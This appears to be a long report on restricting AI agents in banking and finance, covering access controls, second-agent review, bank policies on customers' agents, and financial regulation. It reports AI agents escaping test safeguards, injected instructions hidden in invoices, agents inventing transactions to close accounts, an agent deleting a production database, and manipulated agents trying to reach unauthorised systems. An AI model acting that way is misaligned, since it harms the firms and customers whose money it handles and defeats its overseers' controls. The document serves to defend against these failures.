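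An article in CDO Magazine objects more broadly that using a second model to review the first fails in the same way as better prompts, because both depend on a model's judgement. It recommends hard limits outside the model. However, a hard limit cannot identify a plausible invoice for the wrong amount, but a second agent might, so it is better to use both.

In its guidance on vetting plug-ins for agents, FINOS recommends using "a different model instance" as the evaluator and treating its findings as advice to a human reviewer. This does not fully address shared errors, because a second copy of the same model would qualify and would have the same weaknesses. A model from another developer should share fewer of them, although models trained on similar text may still make some of the same errors.

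An attacker could also mislead one agent through another. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations* gives the example of a compromised fraud-detection agent that falsely clears payments, which a payment agent then processes. To limit this, FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* recommends separate accounts, credentials and memory for each type of agent, and restrictions on which agents can exchange messages. These measures make it harder for one compromised agent to take over another, but they don't help if the payment agent accepts a false clearance that arrives through the proper channel, or if both agents misread the same PDF.

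A second agent is more useful when it works from different evidence. The firm could give it the draft entry, the purchase order and the delivery record, but not the supplier's PDF or the first agent's explanation. Then a hidden instruction in the PDF would not reach the second agent directly, and an invoice misread as $14,200 would conflict with a purchase order for $12,400.

The checker should also be able to hold an invoice but not release it. If the checker fails, the clerk must still approve the invoice, and if an attacker takes control of the checker, the main harm is delay. The clerk should still see the original documents, because a note that another agent found no problems could easily make the clerk less careful.

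## US banks in 2026: limits on their own agents and on customers' agents

Banks disclose little about how they restrict their AI agents. The main public evidence from 2026 is a news report that relies on unnamed sources, a letter in which JPMorgan Chase describes the controls it is building, and accounts of how BNY uses its agents. In October 2026, several banks blocked outside agents that customers had let into their accounts, often by sharing a password.

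### New limits on banks' own agents

Earlier in 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems, and that several large and mid-sized banks are now tightening controls on the agents they use internally.

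Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what these agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and were getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. Two sources said banks were tightening limits on agents' credentials and isolating test environments from the systems that run daily operations. Two said banks were bringing agents into their identity and access-management programs, which record and control each user's rights. Only one source mentioned limits on how long agents can keep working, moves to block their access to passwords and records, and plans to keep operations running if a bank has to shut an agent down.

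The evidence comes from a handful of unnamed people, so it is not enough to establish how common these measures are. It is also unclear how much has changed, since a bank that is now separating its agents "more firmly" from other technology may be closing a serious gap or a small one.

Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach addresses the weakness that led PocketOS to lose its database. A limit on running time would not have helped in that case, because the deletion took seconds, but it does reduce how many times an agent can repeat a mistake. An agent that posts an entry every 30 seconds can post 120 in an hour and 2,880 in a day.

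A bank without a shutdown plan may hesitate to stop a faulty agent. Suppose a firm stops its invoice agent after it has drafted 600 of the month's 1,000 invoices. If an employee takes six minutes to enter an invoice, the other 400 will take 40 hours. Staff also need a reliable list of the 600 drafts so they can check the drafts and avoid entering an invoice twice.

One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

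### What JPMorgan proposes

JPMorgan Chase set out its approach in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a letter of 22 July 2026 responding to the Financial Stability Board, an international body whose AI practices are nonbinding. The letter describes controls the bank is building for more capable future agents, and many of its recommendations are things that firms "should consider". The letter is therefore better evidence of what JPMorgan expects to need than of what its agents can do today.

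**Identity and authority.** JPMorgan wants banks to be able to tell an agent's actions from those of a person or an ordinary program. What an agent should be allowed to do depends on whether it has its own identity, acts on behalf of a particular person, or has privileged access to a system. For example, an invoice agent with its own identity has whatever rights the firm gives that role, while an assistant acting for a clerk with a $5,000 posting limit should have the same limit.

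A login only identifies who is making a request. JPMorgan argues that the system should also check which action the agent may take, in what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence. For the $12,400 invoice, that could mean posting the entry only if a clerk with sufficient authority has approved it and a delivery record exists. If one agent passes work to another, the bank should keep records that trace the authority back to the person who gave it.

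**Containment.** JPMorgan suggests limiting an agent's connections to those that are safe and necessary for its approved purpose. It also wants banks to check how an agent behaves when it cannot finish a task. A well-designed agent would pause, return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person, and would avoid repeated retries that make an error worse. AccountingBench's models instead invented transactions to close the month.

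**Escalation boundaries** determine when an agent must stop or ask a person. JPMorgan would base them on an action's consequences, sensitivity, reversibility and effect outside the firm. It would prohibit some actions and require one or two people to approve others.

A named person should be accountable for each system, its approved use and its controls. JPMorgan distinguishes this accountability from oversight, which means monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. The owner does not need to watch every action, but naming one achieves little if that person cannot suspend the agent or has too many agents to keep track of.

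JPMorgan considers human review an important safeguard, especially for irreversible or high-impact actions, but warns that it has practical limits in complex or multi-agent systems. It therefore also wants automatic controls. Citigroup's errors and Anthropic's permission study support this view.

JPMorgan says periodic spot checks may be enough for lower-risk systems. Spot checks can reveal that an agent makes frequent mistakes, but they often miss rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong and a reviewer checks 50 at random, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the errors.

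The bank also suggests checking the pattern of approvals, changes and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate alone would not prove rubber-stamping, so planting false invoices would be a better test.

Testing has to cover more than the individual controls. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says auditors must test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths. He recommends that companies reassess their controls whenever they change the model, add a tool, edit a prompt or broaden the agent's mandate, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. JPMorgan similarly recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the model, before deployment and during use.

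### Should regulators require particular controls?

JPMorgan asked the Board not to require any specific technical control in all cases. An agent that summarises public reports does not need the same restrictions as one that prepares payments, and a detailed rule could soon be out of date. JPMorgan also noted that many practices for governing agents are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly.

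However, the bank would have to follow any rules that regulators later based on these practices, so it has an interest in keeping them flexible. Flexibility also makes compliance harder to judge, because two banks could each decide that their controls were "proportionate" even if one let its agent release payments and the other let its agent only draft them.

JPMorgan Chase is stricter about technology suppliers. It suggests that policymakers set expectations for them to maintain "baseline minimum controls" and give customers enough information. Its argument is reasonable, since a bank may be unable to inspect or restrict an agent that another company built. But the same argument applies to a bank's customers, who cannot inspect the bank's agents either.

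A regulator could require a result without prescribing the technology, for example that no agent be able to approve a payment it has prepared. One bank might meet this requirement with separate credentials and another with a separate payment service. An examiner could test both by having the agent's account try to approve such a payment.

### BNY's digital employees

BNY, which processes payments and holds assets for other institutions, treats its agents much more like staff. Microsoft's May 2026 case study, *The making of a frontier firm*, describes nearly 140 "digital employees", each built from several agents. Each digital employee has login credentials, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews its output.

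The number of "digital employees" at BNY has grown slowly since late 2025. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported more than 100 in October 2025. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 in February 2026, alongside about 48,100 human staff.

BNY started with one type of agent for fixing weaknesses in code and another for validating payment instructions. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that the bank placed each copy within a particular team so that none had broad access to company information. In the examples that describe an agent's work in detail, the agent prepares something and a person approves it:

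| Task | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting payments | Works out the country from an address, checks the country code and corrects the payment | Reviews the corrected payment |
| Answering clients | Reads an email, gathers records and drafts a reply | Reviews the reply before it goes out |
| Fixing code | Finds a weakness and writes a patch | Approves the patch |

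The payment agent has a deliberately narrow job. If an address contains only "York", for instance, the agent uses a mapping service to determine whether the payment is going to the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. This requires address data and payment records, but not the ability to release money.

The description of code repair dates from July 2025. That month, Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025) also reported that a human manager had to approve a patch before the agent implemented it. In October, PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) still described human review of replies to clients, but took this from Microsoft's May case study.

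It is less clear what BNY's other agents can change without human approval. Microsoft says they work on reconciliation, anomaly detection and quality assurance under human managers, but does not say whether they can alter a record before someone approves it. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said that a digital employee "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". These accounts also do not establish whether BNY's software would block an unapproved change. If the payment agent's login also had permission to release payments, the agent could skip human review.

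According to Microsoft, payment validations at BNY that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud services and AI tools, so it has reason to present the project favourably. It gives no error rate for the agents or the reviewers.

Faster preparation can also leave reviewers with a heavy load. Checking 2,000 corrected payments a day at 15 seconds each would take more than eight hours. At BNY, reviewers sometimes sent back an agent's correct work because they were used to the old way of working. The team responded with coaching and retraining. That may save time, but a bank that encourages reviewers to reject less should also check that they still catch real errors.

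### Employee accounts or "synthetic employees"?

In its letter, JPMorgan accepts that some controls on agents resemble those on employees, but it urges firms to focus on attribution, accountability and oversight instead of framing agents as "synthetic employees". The letter doesn't mention BNY or explain the objection at length.

When an agent has its own login, the bank can see what the agent did, withdraw its rights without locking out a person, and include it in regular access reviews. BNY is also developing a formal process for introducing agents, scoring their work and eventually retiring them. Retirement matters because an unused account may still have access to live systems.

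But the comparison with employees can be misleading. An employee with broad access to email may judge well which messages to trust, while an agent may follow an instruction hidden in one. A bank can run many copies of one agent, and if they share a login, it could be impossible to tell which copy made a change. An agent also cannot be held accountable as an employee can, so a bank cannot rely on a poor performance review instead of blocking a harmful action.

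The two banks' practices may differ less than their language. An agent with its own account, a narrow task and a responsible manager meets several of JPMorgan's recommendations. The risk is that a bank gives an agent all of an employee's permissions because their job titles are similar.

These controls take time and money. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* calls the extra work, including least-privilege access and continuous monitoring, a "trust tax" and warns that it can consume the return on an AI project. BNY's approval process for a new agent has 16 steps. The bank is also exploring a tool that would record an employee's workflow and draft instructions for a new agent in about an hour instead of weeks. If agents become that quick to design, the staff who decide on their permissions could become the bottleneck.

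### The October 2026 blocks on customers' agents

A bank can choose its own agents' permissions, but it has much less control over an assistant that a customer has obtained elsewhere and given a password.

Several firms announced or confirmed restrictions on third-party AI agents' access to customer accounts in October 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises the policies of three large banks. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab. The newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) also includes Wells Fargo.

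| Firm | Reported restriction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in to customer accounts or make transactions in its digital banking platforms | Bank's statement |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments | Interview |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents until its own protective tools are ready | Results call |
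| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Chief executive |
| Wells Fargo | Restricts outside agents, and from 24 November treats an agent's actions as the customer's own | Newsletter |

*Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed sources who said major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Some had attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions, and others had contacted call centres.

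"Unauthorised" can be misleading here. In most of these cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but the bank had not authorised it and requires customers to log in themselves. Mills likewise said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many cases would involve a customer sharing login details with an agent the bank had not vetted.

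The evidence that agents disobeyed their users is weaker. Banks told Mills that they often could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity, so the customer may have wanted an action that looked independent. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms, and Beliūnas considers the most alarming claims unverified. Mills does not date the intrusions precisely enough to show whether any agents got past the new blocks.

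It is also hard to know how well the blocks work. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he received a daily count of blocked agents and that it was "not many". That count includes only the agents Schwab detected, so it would miss any that used a customer's browser and password and passed for the customer.

### A shared password and a limited connection

Suppose a customer with $9,000 in a checking account gives an agent their password so it can track spending. The agent may then also be able to transfer the money, add a payee or change contact details. The bank might also ask for a security code, but the customer could pass that on too. If the agent read a hidden instruction to send the $9,000 to a fraudster, it could make the request with the customer's full authority.

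The alternative is a read-only connection. The customer signs in with the bank and chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives the app a token to view their balances and transactions. The app never needs the password, and the bank refuses any request to move money. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. Banks already offer this access to budgeting apps such as Quicken, and Citi still allows it through certain providers.

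Paying bills requires more than read-only access. A bank could give an agent limited authority to pay, perhaps up to $200 a month to an electricity company. The three arrangements would work as follows:

| | Shared password | Read-only connection | Limited authority to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Almost anything the customer can do online | View the chosen accounts | Make payments within the limits |
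| Who appears in the bank's log | The customer | The connected app | The agent and the customer it acts for |
| Request to send $9,000 to a fraudster | May succeed | The bank refuses | The bank refuses |
| How the customer ends access | Changes the password | Cancels the connection | Cancels the authority |

An attacker who controls an agent with read-only access could still learn the customer's salary, debts and regular payments. An agent with limited authority to pay could also make mistakes within its limits, such as paying the electricity bill twice.

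Shared passwords also make it harder to decide who should bear a loss. A person in the banking industry told Reuters, according to Dunya News, that a transaction cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. The customer might reasonably feel that letting an agent monitor spending did not authorise a $9,000 transfer, but the password does not restrict the agent to monitoring. A record of the agent's permissions would at least show whether it had exceeded them.

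Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that banks are right to limit or block agents that lack verifiable credentials. He wants an agent to be able to show that a verified person has authorised it to do specific things within set limits. The Alliance is working on the necessary identity standards with other international bodies, so it would benefit if banks required them.

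Such a system may take years to become common. Digital identities are already widely used in Norway, Sweden and Singapore, and the EU has told member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Some US states offer digital driving licences, but Shikiar said most people don't know what to do with them. A verified identity can prove that a customer authorised an agent to pay a bill, but the bank still has to enforce the limit on each payment.

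The blocks may also shut out an invoice agent that logs in to a bank's website as the finance director to pay suppliers. This is another reason to leave payments to a separate service with its own bank-issued credential.

### The case against the blocks

The simplest objection is that customers should be free to choose who helps them with their money. An agent could move cash to prevent an overdraft or pay a bill for someone who finds the bank's app hard to use. A read-only agent could only warn the customer about the overdraft. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

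Blocking agents without offering an approved way to make payments could also lead some developers to design agents that look more like human users. That would make agents harder to detect and leave customers reliant on shared passwords.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep outside agents away. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could automatically move customers' idle cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%.

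JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those balances would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. The actual cost would probably be lower because some customers would leave their money where it was. The economist also warned that losing cheap deposits could affect banks' lending.

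Beliūnas argues that large banks are blocking unidentified agents, building their own and negotiating to sell access to outsiders. Some of the banks that block these agents are also helping to design an official access route for Meta, which launched its Muse assistant in September. Wurster said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", though only authentication is clearly a security concern.

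An agent with a customer's password has too much authority, whether or not the bank profits from blocking it, and Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. There is therefore a strong case for temporarily blocking agents' password logins, but a much weaker one for refusing all outside agents if they can identify themselves, prove what the customer has authorised and accept limits that the bank enforces. A bank that lets its own agent move money under those conditions would need a good reason to refuse a competitor's agent.

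Bank of America believes a person should approve money leaving an account, which suggests a possible compromise. An outside agent could propose a payment through a limited connection, and the customer could approve the amount and payee in the bank's own app. The agent could not send the money alone, though the customer could still be tricked into approving a fraudulent payment. A household that makes 20 payments a month would face far fewer requests than someone supervising a coding agent, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem.

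## What financial rules require

Financial rules set a minimum for how tightly banks restrict their AI agents. Much of that minimum comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the card industry's PCI DSS standard and US internal-control law. Their provisions on access, software changes and bookkeeping don't mention AI agents, but they apply to a firm's systems and accounts regardless of who or what acts on them.

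### Duties that already cover an agent

| | DORA and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 and audit standard AS 2201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most EU financial firms | Firms that handle payment card data | Companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator |
| Separate environments | Required | Required | Not specified |
| Change approval | By a function independent of those requesting and making the change | Documented approval by authorised parties | Auditors examine controls over program changes |
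| Least privilege | Required | Required | Not specified, but auditors examine access |
| Separation of duties | No combination of rights that could bypass controls | Separate roles for production and pre-production | Expected where practical |

DORA has applied since January 2025 to about 20 kinds of firm, including banks, insurers and payment institutions. It does not cover a manufacturer that uses an AI agent to handle invoices. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 sets out the technical detail, with a simplified version for some small firms.

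Article 8 of the delegated regulation requires an EU bank to separate production from development and testing, and to consider accounts, data and connections when doing so. A bank with a token like PocketOS's, which worked in both staging and production, would therefore struggle to show that it complied. The bank may test in production only for a limited time, with a stated reason and approval. Under Article 16, test environments may normally hold real data only if the bank has anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised it. Giving a coding agent a full copy of the live ledger would need a specific, time-limited exception.

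Article 21 requires least privilege and a review of access rights at least once a year, or at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. It also prohibits dangerous combinations of rights, and this rule matters most for an invoice agent. An agent that can both create supplier records and release payments could pay a supplier it had invented, even though each permission may look reasonable on its own.

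PCI DSS is a private standard that card companies and banks impose by contract. It covers any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data, or that could affect the data's security, so it applies to shops as well as banks. Under Requirement 6.5.3, access controls must enforce the separation of production from pre-production, so telling an agent to stay in the test system would not satisfy it. Requirement 8.6.2 forbids firms to write certain system passwords into scripts or configuration files, where a coding agent might find them.

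US law is less specific. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and larger companies' auditors must give their own opinion. AS 2201, the standard for those audits, requires auditors to assess whether the controls would prevent or detect a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to investors. Under the standard, small companies with too few staff to separate every duty may use other controls.

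Under AS 2201, an auditor judges the severity of a weakness by the errors it could allow, not only by those that have occurred. Suppose an agent can post entries of any size without review and has made no mistakes all year. The auditor could still report a material weakness if there was a reasonable possibility of a large error getting through.

An older US provision, section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", so management doesn't have to approve every entry. A written policy letting an agent post utility bills under $500 that match the meter reading could count as general authorisation, though a prompt that a clerk wrote without management's authority probably could not.

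### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented enforcement case about a faulty software release in finance predates AI agents. It involved Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled share orders for other firms' customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in place. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

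When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting switched on Power Peg. This function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

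Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That made the problem worse, because the old function was still on those servers and started running there too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to limit their financial exposure and to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

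A test environment would probably not have exposed this fault, because the new code worked where Knight installed it and the mistake happened during deployment. A second technician comparing the eight servers, or a program checking that they all had the same version, could have found it in minutes.

The SEC also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would have worked even if nobody knew Power Peg existed. A firm using an agent could likewise compare the payments leaving its payment service with the approvals entering it. The service would stop if it had received 212 approvals but sent 213 payments.

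Knight's attempted repair shows the risk of relying on people to step in. An employee who sees an agent making bad entries may not know whether the model, a tool or an old permission is the cause. Suspending the agent's credential is safer than changing its software during the incident, provided the suspension also stops any jobs the agent has already started.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

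Newer guidance explicitly applies the same principles to agents. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation report of 10 June 2026, recommended least privilege for agents and their sub-agents, which agents create to do part of a job. If an invoice agent creates a sub-agent to read PDFs, the sub-agent should not inherit permission to create drafts.

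The report also recommended "dynamic" identity and access management, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time according to context, such as the user's behaviour or location. For example, a firm could suspend its invoice agent's right to create drafts when the agent opens a PDF from an unknown sender, and restore it after a clerk has looked at the document.

The Board describes systems that use AI to help change access permissions in real time, which carries its own risk. Wrongly granting access could let a bad payment through, which is worse than delaying an invoice by wrongly withdrawing it. A cautious firm would let the software tighten permissions automatically and require a person to approve anything that loosens them. Progent, which was tested on the simulated bank, can also treat the two kinds of change differently.

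For agents that carry out financial transactions, the Board suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a value each firm chooses, limits on direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail. It also wanted firms to monitor which tools an agent uses, since an invoice agent that starts querying payroll records may be misusing its access or have more than it needs.

In one of the report's examples, a firm introduces an agent for operational tasks. Because the agent relies on a language model, it might repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or act outside its role. The firm bans it from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to talk it into exceeding its limits, then regularly checks a sample of its actions. The ban is the stronger protection, because sampling may find a wrong payment only after the firm has sent the money.

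The Board published its final report on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The 12 practices remain voluntary, and the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The main benefit of testing with hostile instructions as well as ordinary work is finding such problems before relying on the agents, as the insurer did.

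The Board's practices are voluntary, but Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervision and advise firms to compare their own arrangements with them. A bank whose agent has broad payment rights might therefore have to explain why it rejected the Board's suggestions, even though doing so broke no rule.

### Singapore, the US, the UK and the EU

Singapore has gone further. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The expectations on oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on capability and AI life-cycle controls take effect a year later.

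MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition, according to *Singapore*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the November 2025 draft. The later date gives firms twice as long to put in place the controls closest to an agent's daily work. A bank that deploys an agent now could run it for almost two years before that part of the guidelines takes effect, so waiting until then to add those controls would be unwise.

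MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence. But MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm's risk, which gives the guidelines more force than the Board's practices. Conventus Law described the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work. Firms can also use a toolkit written by a group of financial institutions and other companies, which MAS published in March 2026. It covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

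In the United States, the emphasis has been on lighter supervision. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). Bowman also chairs the Board committee responsible for the consultation. Her position is compatible with the Board's, since the Board wants stricter controls for large firms and critical uses. But a small bank's agent can empty a customer's account, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how much access its agent should have.

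In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority added a section on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to its operational resilience page in June, according to Mondaq (2026). Banks there can use a shared library of emergency scenarios from a group that includes firms and public authorities. The Board's consultation describes a scenario added in 2026, in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a bank's controls, create staff accounts and make unauthorised transactions. Requiring two employees to approve a transaction offers little protection if an attacker can create accounts for both approvers, so the right to create accounts needs its own approval gate.

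In the EU, the German supervisor BaFin has published guidance on managing technology risks from AI under DORA, which supports the view that DORA already covers agents. In a March 2026 opinion quoted in GFMA (2026), the European Central Bank asked lawmakers to exclude simple statistical models from the AI Act's high-risk category. The quoted passage does not address what an agent may do to a ledger.

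### How specific should the rules be?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large banks and other financial firms. In its 21 July letter to the Financial Stability Board, GFMA supported the 12 practices in general but opposed turning them into detailed requirements. It asked the Board to label its case studies and lists of controls as illustrations, and to let firms use their existing risk controls where these are adequate.

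Like JPMorgan, GFMA argues that methods for controlling agents are still too new for rules to name particular techniques. Requiring a specific technique could also do harm. For example, dividing a network into many small sections can limit an attacker's movements, but GFMA warns that in a large bank it can also leave security gaps where legitimate traffic has to keep flowing, and cause incidents that interrupt services. GFMA would judge a bank by whether it limits an attacker's movements, whatever method it uses.

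GFMA also objects to language that could require human oversight of every use. It argues that automatic checks may be more effective for low-risk work than a manual step that adds nothing. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this argument. The argument is weaker for payments, where one missed error can be expensive and hard to undo.

Some existing rules suit AI agents better than others. PCI DSS's requirement to separate environments doesn't depend on how software works, so it applies equally well to a coding agent and a programmer. Its six-monthly review of user accounts suits agents less well, because an agent can gain a new tool in an afternoon, while employees change jobs every few years. If someone grants an agent a dangerous permission the day after a review, the permission could last almost six months even if every review happens on time.

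The market access rule avoids this problem by requiring a result and letting brokers design the controls. The rule did not protect Knight, whose controls fell short of the standard, but it gave the SEC a clear basis for a penalty. A rule that only told brokers to manage their technology responsibly would have been much harder to enforce.

Vague rules also have drawbacks. A bank that cannot tell what its supervisor expects may add needless approvals to be safe, or postpone a useful agent. GFMA complains that expectations, and even basic definitions, differ between jurisdictions. Without some agreed minimum, a bank operating in ten countries could face ten interpretations of "appropriate" oversight, and more flexibility in each country would not necessarily solve that problem.

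GFMA has a financial interest in lighter requirements, since its members would pay for the controls. Even so, it said the Board had paid too little attention to agents after deployment and should address continuous monitoring and records of multi-step work. In its view, approval before launch is not enough when an agent's capabilities can change afterwards.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, also responded to the consultation. It suggested measuring what an agent could do: the kinds of financial action it can start, the value and speed of transactions within its authority, and the records, outside parties and critical systems it can reach. Two banks could use different software and still report these figures in the same form. The figures for an agent that can draft invoices of up to $20,000 would be very different from those for an agent that can send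 fifty payments of that size an hour, a total of $1 million an hour. A supervisor could set stricter duties above a certain level without specifying how to build the controls.

Such figures would be useful only if they included accidental access. PocketOS would presumably have reported that its coding agent could change only staging, because nobody knew about the token in the unrelated file. A firm would have to test what the agent can actually access, as well as list the permissions in its policy.

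### Who is the user?

Access rules are usually written for users who are people and programs that do what their developers wrote. PCI DSS, for example, requires firms to review user accounts every six months, but lets them use their own risk analysis to decide how often to review "application and system accounts." An agent with its own account would most naturally count as an application, even if it chooses its actions much as an employee would.

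DORA's delegated regulation is easier to apply. It requires firms to identify both "natural persons and systems" that access their information, so an agent needs its own identity whether or not it counts as a user. It also requires them to limit shared accounts and always be able to identify which user performed an action.

When an agent works through a clerk's open browser session, its actions are logged under the clerk's name, which makes them harder to trace to the agent. PCI DSS strictly limits the reverse case, in which a person logs in with a program's account. The person must have a documented reason and approval, and the firm must be able to trace each action to that person. A firm could sensibly apply the same conditions when an agent uses a person's account, or prohibit the practice.

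Sub-agents complicate identification further. An agent might create five sub-agents that exist for ten minutes each, and opening a conventional staff account for every one would be impractical. The firm can instead issue each sub-agent a short-lived credential that records the parent agent, the task and the person who started it. The Board recommends individual identifiers for agents but leaves such details to firms.

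The Board also suggested that as firms use more agents, they adapt their personnel controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". GFMA and JPMorgan both objected to the label.

### Does a new prompt or model count as a change?

DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, including changes to software and security settings. It does not mention prompts. But if a prompt defines which costs an invoice agent treats as assets, editing one sentence of it can alter hundreds of entries, just as a code change can. The sensible reading is that a lasting instruction of this kind is part of the system. A clerk's request to process today's invoices is ordinary use, and requiring formal approval for it would remove the benefit of having an agent.

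The boundary is less clear when an agent keeps notes between tasks. If it records that "Acme invoices never need a delivery check" after one unusual case, it may then handle every Acme invoice differently, even though nobody has released new software. A firm can avoid the legal argument by keeping the delivery check outside the model, where the agent's notes cannot alter it. It should also review or regularly clear any memory that affects entries.

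A change of model is a clearer case, and a firm should repeat its tests before using the new version in production. But the Board warns that suppliers may replace the model behind a service without adequate notice. GFMA wants suppliers to disclose material changes promptly, but adds that banks may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

If a supplier lets the bank stay on a chosen model version, the bank can test the next one before switching. Otherwise, the bank can run a standard set of invoices every day and suspend posting when the answers change. These checks will miss changes that affect only unusual invoices. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that can only create drafts, but it is harder to justify for one that releases payments.

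The US audit standard AS 2201 states that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. An auditor who has tested one may therefore rely on that result in later years, if the control hasn't changed and the company still has effective controls over program changes and access. This makes sense for a program that blocks every payment above $20,000, because it will still block a $25,000 payment next year if its code and settings are the same.

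An agent that checks invoices may give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it. If it wrongly accepts 2% of bad invoices, a single test has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even 25 tests would all succeed about 60% of the time. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor would need 299 tests without a failure:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

The test invoices would also have to resemble the real ones. An auditor should therefore treat the agent's judgement more like a clerk's, sampling it regularly, and keep the lighter treatment for the fixed limits on the agent.

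### Can an agent be the second pair of eyes?

The three sets of rules use different words for the party that checks. DORA's delegated regulation requires independence between the "functions" that approve a change and those that request or carry it out. Read literally, this requirement does not exclude software, so a bank could argue that a checking agent run by its risk department is independent of a coding agent run by its technology department.

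The argument that the checker is independent would be weak if it used the same model as the agent it checks, and weaker still if the technology department could edit its prompt. Independence depends on who controls the checker as well as where it sits on the organisation chart.

PCI DSS permits automated tools to review code for vulnerabilities. If a firm uses manual review instead, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and management must approve the result before release (requirement 6.2.3.1). A second agent could therefore serve as a reviewing tool, but not as one of the individuals in a manual review, and its approval would not replace management's.

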